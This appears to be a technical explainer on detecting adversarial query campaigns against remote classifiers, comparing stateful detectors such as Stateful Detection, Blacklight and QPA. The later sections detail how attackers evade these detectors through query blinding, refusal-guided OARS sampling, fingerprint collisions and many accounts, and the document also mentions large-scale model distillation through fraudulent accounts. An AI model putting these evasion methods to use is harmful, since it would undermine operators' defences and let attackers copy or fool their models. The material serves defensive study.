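# Threat indicators for detecting adversarial query campaigns against classifiers, and how attacker strength changes their usefulness

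## Query campaigns, indicators and levels of attacker strength

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. For example, it might label a photograph "dog" or "cat", or an Android app malware or benign. Many organisations run their classifiers as remote services, so a customer can send an input (one query) and get an answer but never sees the model. A query campaign is a series of queries that an attacker sends to a classifier to evade or copy it. Evasion means finding a modified input that the classifier labels wrongly, such as malware labelled benign. Copying, or model extraction, means training another model on the classifier's answers to chosen queries.

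An attacker learns little from any one answer, so a campaign usually takes many queries, which the operator of the service can store. A threat indicator is a number, computed from queries or answers, that tends to be higher during a campaign than in ordinary use. It might measure how closely a new query resembles earlier ones, or how much it differs from the expected data. A stateful defence keeps past queries and checks each new one against them. The operator keeps this query history either per account or for all users together. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed stateful detection as a new class of defence for image classifiers in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. At the time, most published defences that examined one input at a time had turned out to have serious flaws.

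### What the service returns

Services differ in how much information they return to the customer. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, distinguishes three cases. A label-only service returns only the winning class, as a face-recognition tool might return "match" or "no match". A top-k service adds confidence scores for the few most likely classes, as most commercial interfaces do. Some services return scores for every class, usually because there are few classes.

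An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which small change to an input is most likely to cause a mistake. Without the parameters, the attacker has to find that change by trial. This is fairly easy if the classifier returns scores, because the attacker can change the input slightly and see whether the score of the correct class drops. With labels alone the search is laborious, because the label changes only when the input crosses the decision boundary between classes, and most small changes don't cross it.

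The NES (natural evolution strategies) attack can work from labels alone. It queries many random neighbours of a point and uses the share that receive a given label as a makeshift score. With the default settings that Chen and colleagues list, each step scores four points using fifty neighbours each, for a total of 200 queries. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, they needed an average of 325,200 queries per successful image with NES. The Boundary Attack, which moves along the decision boundary towards the original picture, needed 14,720.

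These counts vary widely with the setting. Suya and colleagues note that attacks often succeed in fewer than 100 queries when the service returns all scores and the attacker will accept any wrong label. Malware classifiers can take as few queries to evade even when they return only labels. Rashid and Such (2023), who present a stateful defence for malware classifiers in *MalProtect*, found that 100 or fewer queries were enough in most cases. They attribute this to the inputs being long lists of yes-or-no features, such as whether the program uses a particular system call or contacts a particular address, so changing one feature has more effect than slightly adjusting a pixel.

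Extra scores do not always make an attack more effective. In one experiment by Suya and colleagues, an attack that used the top class's score mostly did worse than an existing attack that used only the label. They attribute this to a lack of attention to top-k services, since only one of the attacks they surveyed was designed for them. Defenders should therefore not treat published query counts for these services as a lower limit on the queries an attack needs.

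### The loop and its two aims

An evasion campaign is a loop. The attacker starts from some input, changes it, sends it to the classifier, and uses the answer to choose the next change. The loop ends when the classifier gives the wrong label and the input still serves the attacker's purpose. For images, this usually means that the picture must look unchanged. If *x* is the original, *x′* the modified version and *f* the classifier, the attacker wants *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*) while the distance between *x* and *x′* stays below some small limit. In their tests, Chen and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Modified malware must still do its damage but need not otherwise resemble the original, so the malware attacker has more freedom to make successive queries look unlike each other.

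The loop leaves traces for two reasons. The attacker takes small steps and has to sample around each point to learn where to step next, so successive queries lie close together. Each query also depends on earlier answers, unlike the queries of a customer classifying a folder of photographs.

In extraction, queries depend less on earlier answers than they do in evasion. The attacker sends inputs, records the answers, and trains a new model on the resulting pairs, sometimes choosing later inputs to target the copy's weak spots. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) classes evasion as a violation of the integrity of the system's output and extraction as a compromise of the model's confidentiality. A good copy has to agree with the original over the whole range of inputs, so extraction queries tend to spread out, while evasion queries tend to cluster.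 An indicator that responds to near-duplicates may therefore work well against evasion and poorly against extraction.

Copying a classifier through queries can help an attacker evade it. Rashid and Such (2022) describe *StratDef*, a malware defence that answers each query with one of several models, picked at random according to preset probabilities. They tested it against an attacker who queried it with ordinary samples, trained a substitute model on the answers, and then crafted inputs to fool the substitute. At worst, 19% of these inputs got past StratDef on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps from 2010 to 2012, and fewer than 1% did on SLEIPNIR, a collection of Windows programs. On DREBIN, the share that got past generally rose with the number of training queries, up to a point.

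Extraction also happens outside the laboratory, on a much larger scale than in any academic test. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three AI companies of drawing over 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This is Anthropic's own account of its competitors, and Claude is a language model, not a classifier. Still, the average is roughly 670 exchanges per account, a number that many honest customers would reach.

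### Campaigns, single inputs and the blind spot

Detecting a campaign is a different task from deciding whether one input is adversarial, meaning that someone has modified it to draw a wrong label. The classifier labels most queries in an evasion campaign correctly, so a filter that examined each query alone would have no basis for blocking it. The campaign is detectable because it contains several hundred variants of one file. Similarity alone can mislead, however. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) gives the example of a surveillance camera, which sends thousands of nearly identical frames when there is no attacker.

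Lee and colleagues divide campaign detection into deciding whether a sequence of queries contains an attack and, if it does, identifying the queries that belong to it. The defender does not know in advance what share of the sequence is hostile. StratDef is instead designed to label each adversarial input correctly, and Rashid and Such acknowledge that it cannot detect whether an attack is in progress. They suggest combining it with a stateful defence.

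Watching for campaigns gives the defender many observations to work with and may allow them to intervene before the attacker succeeds, but it can miss attacks prepared offline. Adversarial inputs often transfer, meaning that an input that fools one model will frequently fool another trained for the same task. An attacker can therefore build or download a substitute model, do all the searching offline, and send the real service only the finished input. The defender then sees a single query, with no earlier ones to compare it with and no query order or volume to analyze. Chen and colleagues say that their method cannot, by definition, detect such attacks, and they recommend pairing it with a classifier trained to resist transferred inputs.

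The remaining indicator is the appearance of the input itself. An out-of-distribution score, which measures how much a query or batch of queries differs from the expected data, can in principle pick out a single strange file. Rashid and Such tested MalProtect, which includes scores of this kind, on malware prepared offline, and its accuracy stayed above 90% as the adversarial share of the queries rose from 10% to 90%. This evidence is limited because they made the examples with attacks not designed for malware and then reversed any change that would have broken the program. They describe the resulting examples as less evasive. At least one query in ten was also adversarial in every condition, and a single well-made file among a day's ordinary traffic is much harder to detect.

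Attackers still use query campaigns because transfer attacks need a substitute that resembles the target, and building one usually requires similar training data. Most of the transfer attacks that Suya and colleagues surveyed assume data from the same distribution as the target's, and they succeed less often when the match is poor. Publicly available pretrained models make the work easier for images, but Suya and colleagues warn that security fields may have nothing comparable. An attacker without suitable data may have to train the substitute on the target's own answers, and those extraction queries leave traces. Hybrid attacks use a substitute to find a good starting point and then a shorter run of real queries to complete the attack, so indicators still have queries to analyze, but fewer.

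### Four questions about the attacker

Attacker strength is more useful to describe as four separate factors: what the attacker knows about the model, whether the attacker knows that a detector is present and how it works, how many queries the attacker can make, and how many accounts the attacker holds. Papers often combine these into a single scale from weaker to stronger, and the usual names for attackers specify only some of them.

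| Attacker | Knowledge of the model | Knowledge of the detector | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers only | None | One, unless also distributed |
| Gray-box | Answers, training data and features, but not parameters | None | One, unless also distributed |
| Adaptive | Varies from study to study | Knows it and shapes the queries to avoid it | One, unless also distributed |
| Distributed | As for any of the above | As for any of the above | Many |

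Both malware studies by Rashid and Such use "gray-box" as in the table, for an insider or someone with leaked data. NIST applies the term to any knowledge of the model between minimal and complete, including an attacker who knows the parameters but not the training data. "Black-box" can also allow some knowledge. The black-box attacker in the MalProtect tests knows roughly what kind of features a malware classifier extracts, since otherwise the attacker would have no sensible changes to make.

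"Adaptive" is the most loosely used of these terms. NIST treats knowledge of the defences as part of white-box knowledge, meaning full knowledge of the system. The adaptive attacker in Rashid and Such likewise knows everything about the target. Chen and colleagues' adaptive attacker understands the detector but knows nothing about the classifier beyond its labels. A detector that withstands this weaker attacker has passed an easier test, at least in terms of knowledge of the model, and any comparison of the results should note the difference.

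None of the four names specifies the query budget. Rate limits, fees and the wish to avoid attention all restrict it, but Suya and colleagues mention models that run encrypted on the attacker's own hardware, where queries are unlimited and the owner may have no query history to inspect. Chen and colleagues allowed up to five million queries in some runs. An attacker who needs few queries may be harder to catch than one who uses a large budget. The detector of Chen and colleagues compares each query with its 50 nearest neighbours in the history, so it cannot raise an alarm until it has stored 50 queries, which is half of a malware campaign that needs 100.

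The number of accounts an attacker can use depends partly on money. Chen and colleagues assume that opening each one requires something such as a valid phone number or credit card, and that the operator cancels an account as soon as the detector flags it. The attacker must then buy as many accounts as there are alerts. In their test, the Boundary Attack reached its goal every time but set off 288 alerts on average. Whether that would deter an attacker depends on the price of an account, and the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's report suggest that some attackers can pay. A distributed attacker, who carries out what security researchers call a Sybil attack, may also never send enough queries from one account to trigger an alert. Lee and colleagues consider both this attacker and one who hides a campaign by mixing in ordinary-looking queries, called cover queries.

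StratDef instead grades attackers by results. Rashid and Such ran eleven attack methods against four kinds of substitute model, wherever a method applied, and grouped the adversarial examples into one set per pairing of method and substitute. A set's normalised evasion rate is the share of its examples that evaded a given model, multiplied by the number of examples in the set and rescaled to run from 0 to 100. A weak attacker receives sets that score up to 40, a medium attacker receives sets between 40 and 80, and a strong attacker receives sets of 80 or more, with a preference for the most evasive. A "random" attacker may receive any set. A "universal" attacker uses only changes that work unmodified on several malware samples. All five are gray-box attackers with the same access to the training data.

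Intensity, a separate setting, is the share of adversarial examples among the inputs and ranges from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. Against the strong attacker at full intensity, the best version of StratDef labelled 52.6% of the DREBIN inputs correctly, compared with 7% for an undefended neural network. StratDef's accuracy mostly stayed above 90% against the universal attacker.

The grading is useful for comparing classifiers because it shows how quickly each one fails as the examples improve. It is of little use for detecting campaigns because it ranks finished inputs by how well they work, and an attacker graded as strong might have sent ten thousand queries or none.

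### Error rates and the base rate

The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of campaign queries that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary queries, accounts or time windows that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of alerts that are real. Malware studies often also report the evasion rate, which is the share of attack attempts that end with an input that gets past the whole system, including the detector. A high detection rate does not guarantee a low evasion rate. For example, the Boundary Attack set off 288 alerts and still succeeded.

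Precision depends on how common campaigns are. A hypothetical service that receives 1,000,000 ordinary queries a day, with a detector whose false positive rate is 0.1%, would get 1,000 false alerts daily. If an attacker also sends a campaign of 500 queries one day and the detector flags 90% of them, that adds 450 true alerts, so 31% of that day's 1,450 alerts are real. On days without a campaign, all alerts are false. To raise precision to 90% on the day of the attack, the operator would have to cut the false positive rate to 0.005% without losing any detections.

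In this example, the campaign makes up about 0.05% of the traffic. The lowest adversarial share in the MalProtect tests on malware made offline was 10%, which is 200 times as high. At that share, a detector with the same two error rates would have a precision of 99%.

The 0.1% in the example is the rate Chen and colleagues used to set their threshold. It was strict for the field, since the earlier work they cite on single inputs accepted about 5%. They calibrated the threshold on training images treated as queries arriving in random order, which is easier than the traffic a real service would see, and they add that an even lower rate may be needed in practice. Lee and colleagues report a false positive rate of at most 6%, against 42% for an earlier detector in their comparison, with a true positive rate of up to 100%. Their method groups similar queries into subsequences and tests those,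 so the number of false alerts would depend on how many subsequences ordinary traffic forms. If the 6% applied to each query instead, the invented service would get 60,000 false alerts a day.

Counting alerts by account can make a detector useful even when most of its individual alerts are false. If the 450 true alerts all come from one account while the 1,000 false ones are scattered over hundreds of customers, an analyst who sorts alerts by account will find the attacker in minutes. If the attacker instead sends the same 500 queries from 500 accounts, each of those accounts has at most one alert, as do most innocent accounts, so sorting by account no longer helps.

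## Similarity between a new query and earlier ones

Chen and colleagues' 2019 stateful defence relies on one indicator, the distance between a new query and earlier ones. Most later detectors for image classifiers use some version of this indicator. It works very well, but less so against attackers who know about it.

### Why attack queries resemble each other

Many evasion attacks estimate a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the classifier's error fastest. A gradient describes the classifier only near one point, so the NES attack has to query random neighbours close to that point. With the default settings that Chen and colleagues used, the straight-line distance between the pixel values of an image and those of its neighbours is about 0.032. A raw-pixel version of their detector flagged anything with an average distance below about 5.07, a threshold roughly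 160 times as large.

The Boundary Attack doesn't use gradients. It starts from an image that already has the wrong label and alternates between a small step towards the original image and a random sideways step that keeps the wrong label. These steps also have to be small. When Chen and colleagues lengthened them to avoid detection, the attack no longer converged.

In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found that consecutive attack queries on the ImageNet photo dataset were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary images. They argue that attackers can't avoid this, because the finished image must be close to the original, so some queries must be close to each other. But that requires only two similar queries. The thousands of near-duplicates in a typical campaign come from the search method, which an attacker can change.

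The resemblance between queries also depends on the attacker wanting one particular picture misclassified. An attacker who would accept any misclassified picture could send unrelated ones until the classifier made a mistake, and a similarity detector would not catch this. Chen and colleagues point out that this would take about 13 tries with their classifier, which is 92% accurate.

### Stateful Detection

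Stateful Detection, a system by Chen and colleagues, first converts each query image into a list of 256 numbers. It uses a similarity encoder, a neural network they trained to give similar lists to images that look alike. Raw pixels are a poor basis for comparison because shifting a photograph slightly changes many pixel values while the picture looks the same. The lists also take less space to store than the pictures and carry less risk to customers' privacy.

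To train the encoder, they took a small CIFAR-10 classifier, replaced its last layer, and showed it pairs of images. Some pairs consisted of a picture and an altered copy, for example a rotated or brightened one, and others of two different pictures. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the encodings of a matching pair, and *e*₃ and *e*₄ those of a non-matching pair, training minimises

‖*e*₁ − *e*₂‖² + max(0, *m*² − ‖*e*₃ − *e*₄‖²).

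The first term pulls matching pictures together, and the second pushes different pictures apart until the distance between them reaches the margin *m*, which Chen and colleagues set to √10.

When a query arrives, the detector finds the 50 nearest encodings in that account's history and computes their mean distance from the query's encoding. It raises an alert if the mean falls below a threshold, which Chen and colleagues set to flag 0.1% of the training images. Averaging over more neighbours allows a larger threshold at the same false positive rate, which makes the detector harder to avoid, but it also delays the first possible alert. Chen and colleagues chose 50 because the gain levels off at about that number.

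After an alert, the operator can clear the account's history, and may delay cancelling the account by a random number of queries so that the attacker can't tell which query caused the cancellation.

As an example of how the score behaves, suppose the detector uses three neighbours instead of 50, the threshold is 1.5, and each account has five stored queries.

| Sender | Distances from the new query to the stored ones | Mean of the three smallest | Alert? |
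|---|---|---|---|
| Customer sorting holiday photographs | 3.6, 4.1, 4.7, 5.0, 6.2 | 4.13 | No |
| Customer who sends one photograph twice | 0.0, 4.1, 4.7, 5.0, 6.2 | 2.93 | No |
| Attacker estimating a gradient | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 2.9, 5.1 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Fixed camera in an empty corridor | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.13 | Yes |

Because the score is an average, a single duplicate does not cause an alert, but a customer whose pictures are all alike can still trigger one.

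On CIFAR-10, the unmodified NES attack triggered an average of 6,377 alerts for each successful adversarial image, compared with 288 for the Boundary Attack. The difference comes entirely from the number of queries each attack made. Both triggered about one alert per 51 queries, which is the highest rate the detector can reach because it has to collect 50 queries again after each alert.

### Blacklight

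Comparing each query with a long history takes time. Li, Shan and colleagues found that checking one ImageNet picture against a million earlier ones, pixel by pixel, took 23 minutes on a six-core server. Their system, Blacklight, instead reduces each picture to a short fingerprint made of hashes. A hash is a number computed from data so that identical data always give the same number and any change gives an unrelated one.

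Blacklight first rounds the picture's pixel values to levels that are 50 apart on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so most tiny changes disappear. It then lays the values out in one long row and slides a window along it, one value at a time. The window covers 20 values for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet, so a CIFAR-10 picture, with 3,072 values, has 3,053 windows. Blacklight hashes each window together with a secret random value, called a salt, and keeps the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order as the picture's fingerprint. Because hashes are effectively random, these 50 represent a random sample of the windows, but the same picture always yields the same sample. Blacklight flags a new query if more than 25 of its 50 hashes match the fingerprint of any one earlier query.

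If each pixel value in a new query differs from its value in the previous query by a quarter of a brightness level, about the most that the default NES sampling allows, roughly one value in 200 rounds to a different level. A window of 20 values then has about a 90% chance of staying intact, so around 45 of the 50 hashes should match, well above the threshold. If two pictures share only a fifth of their windows, about ten hashes should match and Blacklight will almost never flag them. Li, Shan and colleagues show that the probability of a flag is at most the chance that more than 25 of 50 hashes, drawn at random from the full set, are among those the two pictures share. In their experiments, this upper bound was close to the measured rate.

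Blacklight refuses a flagged query but leaves the account open. Li, Shan and colleagues chose this response because they expect attackers to have many accounts, and because refusing one query does little harm to an innocent customer. Limiting that harm matters more for Blacklight than for Stateful Detection because a single match triggers Blacklight. By design, a customer who uploads the same photograph twice gets a refusal.

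Blacklight was tested on four image collections against five attacks: the Boundary Attack; two versions of NES, one using scores and one using labels only; HopSkipJump, a faster relative of the Boundary Attack; and ECO, which uses scores but estimates no gradient. Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded, with a false positive rate below 0.1% on the collections' test images. It usually detected an attack by the second to seventh query, but needed 19 to 48 queries to detect the Boundary Attack. When Blacklight refused the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

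On CIFAR-10, Li, Shan and colleagues ran Stateful Detection alongside Blacklight, with these results:

| Attack | Attack queries flagged by Stateful Detection | Attack queries flagged by Blacklight | Attacks that succeeded against Stateful Detection | Attacks that succeeded against Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES with scores | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
| NES with labels only | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
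| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| ECO | 1.8% | 99.6% | 78% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

Li, Shan and colleagues attribute the low figures for Stateful Detection to the way it clears the history after each alert. It could raise at most one alert per 51 queries, or just under 2%, which supports their explanation. The comparison is still somewhat unfair, because Chen and colleagues meant the attacker to lose an account with each alert, whereas in this test the attacker only had one query out of 51 refused. Which detector is better therefore depends largely on the price of an account.

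Li, Shan and colleagues imitated future attacks, which may need far fewer queries, by keeping only an evenly spaced sample of each attack's queries. With 50 queries left, Blacklight detected 89% of Boundary attacks and all attacks of the other four kinds. With ten left, it detected 48% of Boundary attacks and 31% of label-only NES attacks, but at least 91% of each of the remaining three kinds.

A later test in *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was much less favourable. It ran Blacklight on traffic in which 1% of the queries were hostile. Blacklight flagged at least 95% of the queries from NES and HopSkipJump on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but only 21% of the Boundary Attack queries on CIFAR-10 and 3% on ImageNet. Li, Shan and colleagues had reported 68.8% and 94.9% for that attack. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute their low figures to a match threshold that is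 too high for the Boundary Attack, but this does not explain why the two studies differ. They also state that Blacklight stops all the unmodified attacks, which is hard to reconcile with such low coverage. The Boundary Attack figures are therefore best treated as unsettled.

### Similarity among extraction queries

Zhang, Chen and Wagner (2021) applied a learned encoder to extraction in a system called SEAT, short for "similarity encoder by adversarial training". *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) explains that SEAT relies on extraction queries often differing from ordinary ones in how they resemble each other. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues report in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) that SEAT can force an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. They attribute this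 to an extraction method that makes each new query by slightly altering an earlier one, in the direction that makes it hardest for the attacker's unfinished copy to classify. This produces groups of near-duplicates, much like evasion queries. An attacker who trains the copy on a large supply of unrelated pictures would not produce such groups, so the 65-account figure doesn't apply to extraction in general.

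### Attackers who disguise their queries

Chen and colleagues also tested their detector against adaptive attackers, using a strategy they named query blinding. The attacker alters each query before sending it so that it no longer resembles earlier ones, and relies on the classifier to give the altered version the same label. They tried eight simple alterations, such as rotation and brightness changes, and a neural network trained to produce altered versions far apart from each other.

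The simple alterations reduced the NES attack's success more than they hid it. Mild versions succeeded between 0% and 55% of the time, compared with 100% for the unmodified attack. The successful ones set off 119 to 308 alerts each, far fewer than the unmodified attack's 6,377, but only because Chen and colleagues had also set the attack to use fewer queries. The rate was still about one alert per 51 queries, so the alterations had not made these versions harder to detect.

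Stronger alterations didn't help the attacker either. With a large change in brightness, the success rate fell from 55% to 43%, while queries rose from 13,500 to 24,500 and alerts from 264 to 481. A detector that compared raw pixels instead of using the learned encoder raised only 60 alerts for the same attack.

The trained network was the only form of blinding that reduced the rate of alerts. It succeeded 76% of the time, with 97 alerts per success, or one per 138 queries. The raw-pixel detector would have raised only 12 alerts. A hybrid attack, which trained a local substitute model on widely spaced queries, caused 82 alerts but succeeded only 14% of the time. Under this defence, even the attacks that Chen and colleagues found to lose the fewest accounts lost 80 to 100 per picture, not counting those lost in failed attempts.

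An attacker could also wait for the stored queries to expire. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker with one account would need more than a year per image to avoid all 97 alerts if the operator kept each query for 100 hours. Li, Shan and colleagues tested a similar strategy against Blacklight, which clears its history periodically. With a daily reset, the fastest of the five attacks would have taken about three years.

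In Li, Shan and colleagues' own tests, Blacklight also detected every successful attack that used added noise or simple alterations. An attack counted as detected if Blacklight flagged it at any point before it succeeded, which is an easier standard than stopping it. The team also simulated an attacker who knew every setting except the salt and altered each query just enough to stay below the match threshold. On CIFAR-10, these alterations reached the limit on changes to the image after 533 queries. HopSkipJump typically needs 957 queries and ECO 760, so the attacker reached the limit before finishing, though not by a wide margin.

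In the tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, blinded attacks evaded Blacklight 7.8% of the time on average, and PIHA 7.7% of the time. PIHA, a detector by Choi, Shin and Choi (2023), computes its fingerprint from a picture's hue and texture. Both detectors did much worse in some tests. On CelebaHQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, the blinded Boundary Attack evaded Blacklight 96% of the time and PIHA 54% of the time.

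### Attackers who learn from refusals

Query blinding is largely guesswork, because the attacker doesn't know how different two queries must be to avoid detection. Chen and colleagues keep their encoder secret, so an attacker can learn about it only from whether the operator cancels an account. They calculated that a well-planned series of queries would reveal about 5.6 bits of information per account (one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question), and they expected that learning enough to fool the encoder would take thousands of accounts. Delaying the cancellations would make this information less precise.

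Blacklight gives attackers the same kind of clue. When it refuses a query, the attacker learns that the query was too similar to an earlier one, and can keep querying without penalty. In 2023 Feng and colleagues published an attack called Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling, or OARS, which uses these refusals to estimate the similarity threshold. It then adjusts an existing attack so that most of its queries are just different enough to avoid triggering the detector, though they remain much more alike than ordinary queries.

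OARS greatly weakens detection based on similarity thresholds. Li, Zhang and colleagues combined it with six attacks and found an average evasion rate of 77.6% against Blacklight and 87.7% against PIHA, about ten times the rates for query blinding. On CIFAR-10, each attack evaded Blacklight at least 81% of the time. Rates varied more on other datasets, from 38% to 100% on ImageNet, and the NES version reached only 2% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Li, Zhang and colleagues were presenting a rival detector, so they had some interest in seeing the older ones fail, but their averages are more cautious than the OARS success rates of 99% or more that they cite from earlier work. Their detector, which examines whole groups of linked queries, limited OARS to an evasion rate of 4.1%.

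These figures assume that the attacker loses almost nothing from a refusal and can open new accounts at almost no cost. Li, Zhang and colleagues give enough detail about one NES attack on ImageNet to estimate what would happen otherwise. The attack succeeded against Blacklight after 3,075 queries, of which 97.4% passed and about 80 were refused. The corresponding run against PIHA had about 38 refusals. If the attacker had lost an account with each refusal, the attack on Blacklight would have needed about as many accounts as the best blinded attacks needed against Stateful Detection. This is one attack on one image, but it suggests that OARS exploits the lack of a penalty for refusals more thoroughly than it evades the similarity measurement.

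Blacklight has another weakness that doesn't depend on many refusals. Its fingerprints approximate a direct comparison of two pictures with less computation, but the approximation can be wrong. Lee and colleagues describe this failure as a pair of queries whose true distance is at most a small *ε* while the detector's approximate distance is at least a larger *δ*. An attacker who can produce such pairs can send near-duplicates without the detector flagging them as similar. Lee and colleagues did so with a modified Boundary Attack, which evaded Blacklight at its recommended settings without extensive probing.

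Their remedy is to make the rounding of pixel values partly random and keep the randomness secret, so that the attacker can't work out which changes will alter the fingerprint. They report that OARS had to change its queries so much to avoid detection by this version that it failed to produce a working adversarial image.

### The price of a stricter threshold

Defenders can respond to all these attacks with a stricter threshold, one that flags pictures that are less alike, but it may also flag legitimate customers. Suppose the attacker in the invented example spreads the queries out until the mean distance is 2.0, which is above the threshold of 1.5 and so avoids detection. Raising the threshold to 2.5 catches the attacker again, but it also flags a customer who photographs one product from several angles and has a mean distance of 2.3.

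Hooda and colleagues prove an upper limit on the detection rate that a defence of this type can achieve at a given false positive rate. They assume that the attacker adds random Gaussian noise *δ* to a natural image, with standard deviation *β* in each pixel value. The defence converts images into features with some function *H*, such as an encoder, and flags a query when its features lie within a distance *τ* of those of an earlier query. They also assume that *H* roughly preserves distances, so that for two constants *a* and *b* and any two images *x*₁ and *x*₂,

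*a*‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖ ≤ ‖*H*(*x*₁) − *H*(*x*₂)‖ ≤ *b*‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖.

If *M* is the average distance between two natural images and *p* is the false positive rate, then

detection rate ≤ P( ‖*δ*‖ ≤ (*b*/*a*) × *M* / (1 − *p*) ).

The proof starts from the fact that two natural images within *τ*/*b* of each other always cause a false alarm, so a low false positive rate keeps *τ* small. A small *τ* limits detection, because the defence can only detect noise whose length is at most *τ*/*a*. The length of Gaussian noise follows a known distribution, so Hooda and colleagues can write the probability as a formula. The limit falls when the operator demands fewer false alarms or when the attacker uses more noise.

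The result is a very loose guide to setting a threshold. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% reduces the right-hand side of the inequality inside the brackets by less than 1%. The limit drops well below 100% only when the noise is about as large as the distance between two unrelated pictures, which is more than any sensible attacker would use. The false positive rate in the theorem also refers to one pair of images, whereas a real detector compares each query with its whole history. If one natural pair in a million matched by chance, a history of a million queries would produce one false match per new query on average. Hooda and colleagues acknowledge that Blacklight and PIHA don't meet the assumption about *H*, because their features change in jumps.

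Their measurements are more informative. They varied the thresholds of Blacklight and PIHA, using up to a million images to estimate false positives, and found that a higher detection rate always came with more false alarms. More noise worsened this tradeoff for the defender, and both detectors performed badly on ImageNet once *β* exceeded 0.01.

Noise also slows the attacker. Hooda and colleagues found that following an attack's estimated gradient raised the classifier's error less when the estimate came from more widely scattered queries. (Their theorem for this can't be right as printed, because the quantity it places close to the full gradient shrinks towards zero as the noise does.) A stricter threshold therefore slows an attack even when it doesn't detect it, because the attacker has to scatter the queries more widely and learns less from each one. In Chen and colleagues' brightness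 test, the stronger alteration also nearly doubled the number of queries.

The number of ordinary queries that a stricter threshold wrongly refuses depends on the traffic. Li, Shan and colleagues lowered the number of matching hashes that Blacklight requires to flag a query from more than 25 to more than 15, in a test where attackers could change the picture three times as much as usual. Detection of the Boundary Attack rose from 75% to 100%, and of HopSkipJump from 55% to 70%. The false positive rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.0% to 0.74%. At that rate, a service with a million ordinary queries a day would wrongly refuse 7,400 of them. CIFAR-10 pictures are mostly unrelated, so false positives are less likely than on traffic with many similar pictures.

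Lee and colleagues used harder traffic, mixing attack queries with 5,000 pictures from a standard collection and 2,000 stills from fixed cameras. At its recommended settings, Blacklight had an average false positive rate of 31% with CIFAR-10 and the 42% mentioned earlier with ImageNet, and most of the false positives were camera stills. The stills made up 29% of the ordinary queries, so a detector that flagged all of them and nothing else would have about the same false positive rate as Blacklight had with CIFAR-10. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because Lee and colleagues define the rate as a share of flagged queries in one place and of ordinary queries in another.

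Lee and colleagues then tuned Blacklight to suit the camera traffic, which removed the false positives but lowered its average detection rate from 97% to 67% on CIFAR-10 and from 91% to 54% on ImageNet. To keep detection high without flagging the cameras, they had to add a second test, which examines how the classifier's answers change from one query to the next.

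## Patterns in the order of queries and answers

An attacker who keeps queries just far enough apart to evade a similarity detector still has to search. HopSkipJump, for example, sends a burst of queries around one point, uses the answers to choose a direction, moves the point that way and starts again. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng et al., 2023) introduced OARS, which only adjusts the length and direction of an existing attack's steps, so the cycle of querying around a point and then moving it remains. Ordinary customers rarely produce this cycle, so a defender can look for it instead of for near-duplicates.

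### Query Provenance Analysis

Query Provenance Analysis (QPA), a 2024 detector by Li, Zhang and colleagues, is based on an idea from intrusion analysis, in which investigators link the files and programs in a computer's logs to trace how an attack unfolded.

QPA arranges the query history as a graph with one node per query. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless even that match is weak, and records their similarity as the share of fingerprint hashes they have in common. Each new query adds at most one link, so an attack forms a tree, with a cluster around each point the attacker sampled and links between clusters where the search moved from one point to another. Unrelated pictures mostly stay unlinked, and in one test 84% of ordinary queries had no links.

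For each connected group *G*, QPA adds up the weights *w* of the links:

score(*G*) = Σ *w*(*e*), over all links *e* in *G*.

QPA sums similarity across a group of queries, so its score also rises with the size of the group and can expose an attacker who keeps similarity low better than an average would. Suppose an attacker sends 200 queries, each sharing 40% of its hashes with its nearest predecessor. The group would score about 80 in QPA, but Blacklight would flag none of the queries because it needs more than half of the hashes to match. A customer who uploads three views of one product, with 60% of hashes matching, would trigger Blacklight but score only 1.2 in QPA.

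QPA then applies Grubbs's test, which checks whether the largest number in a sample is too large to belong with the rest. The test divides the gap between the largest score and the mean by the standard deviation. If 19 groups score about 1 and the attacker's group scores 80, the result is 4.2, above the critical value of about 2.9 for 20 groups at QPA's 1% significance level. (The inequality for this comparison is reversed in the paper.) QPA repeats the test until it finds no more outliers.

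The outliers go to a graph neural network, a classifier that takes the pattern of links as its input. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained it on a few sequences from each attack and on ordinary queries. The network only classifies groups of more than 15 queries, because smaller trees have too little structure. When they removed it, the false positive rate against HopSkipJump rose from almost zero to 5.3%.

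When 1% of traffic was hostile, QPA flagged an average of 96% of the queries from six unmodified attacks, compared with 71% for Blacklight and 77% for PIHA. QPA's false positive rate was 0.04%. For the invented service with a million ordinary queries a day and a campaign of 500 queries, these rates would give 480 true alerts and 400 false ones, so about 55% of the alerts would be real.

Other detectors outperformed QPA in some tests. On CIFAR-10, QPA flagged 76% of the queries from QEBA, a label-only attack designed to need few queries, while Blacklight flagged 95% and PIHA 97%. QPA also took about 20 queries to detect an attack, compared with about five for the other two.

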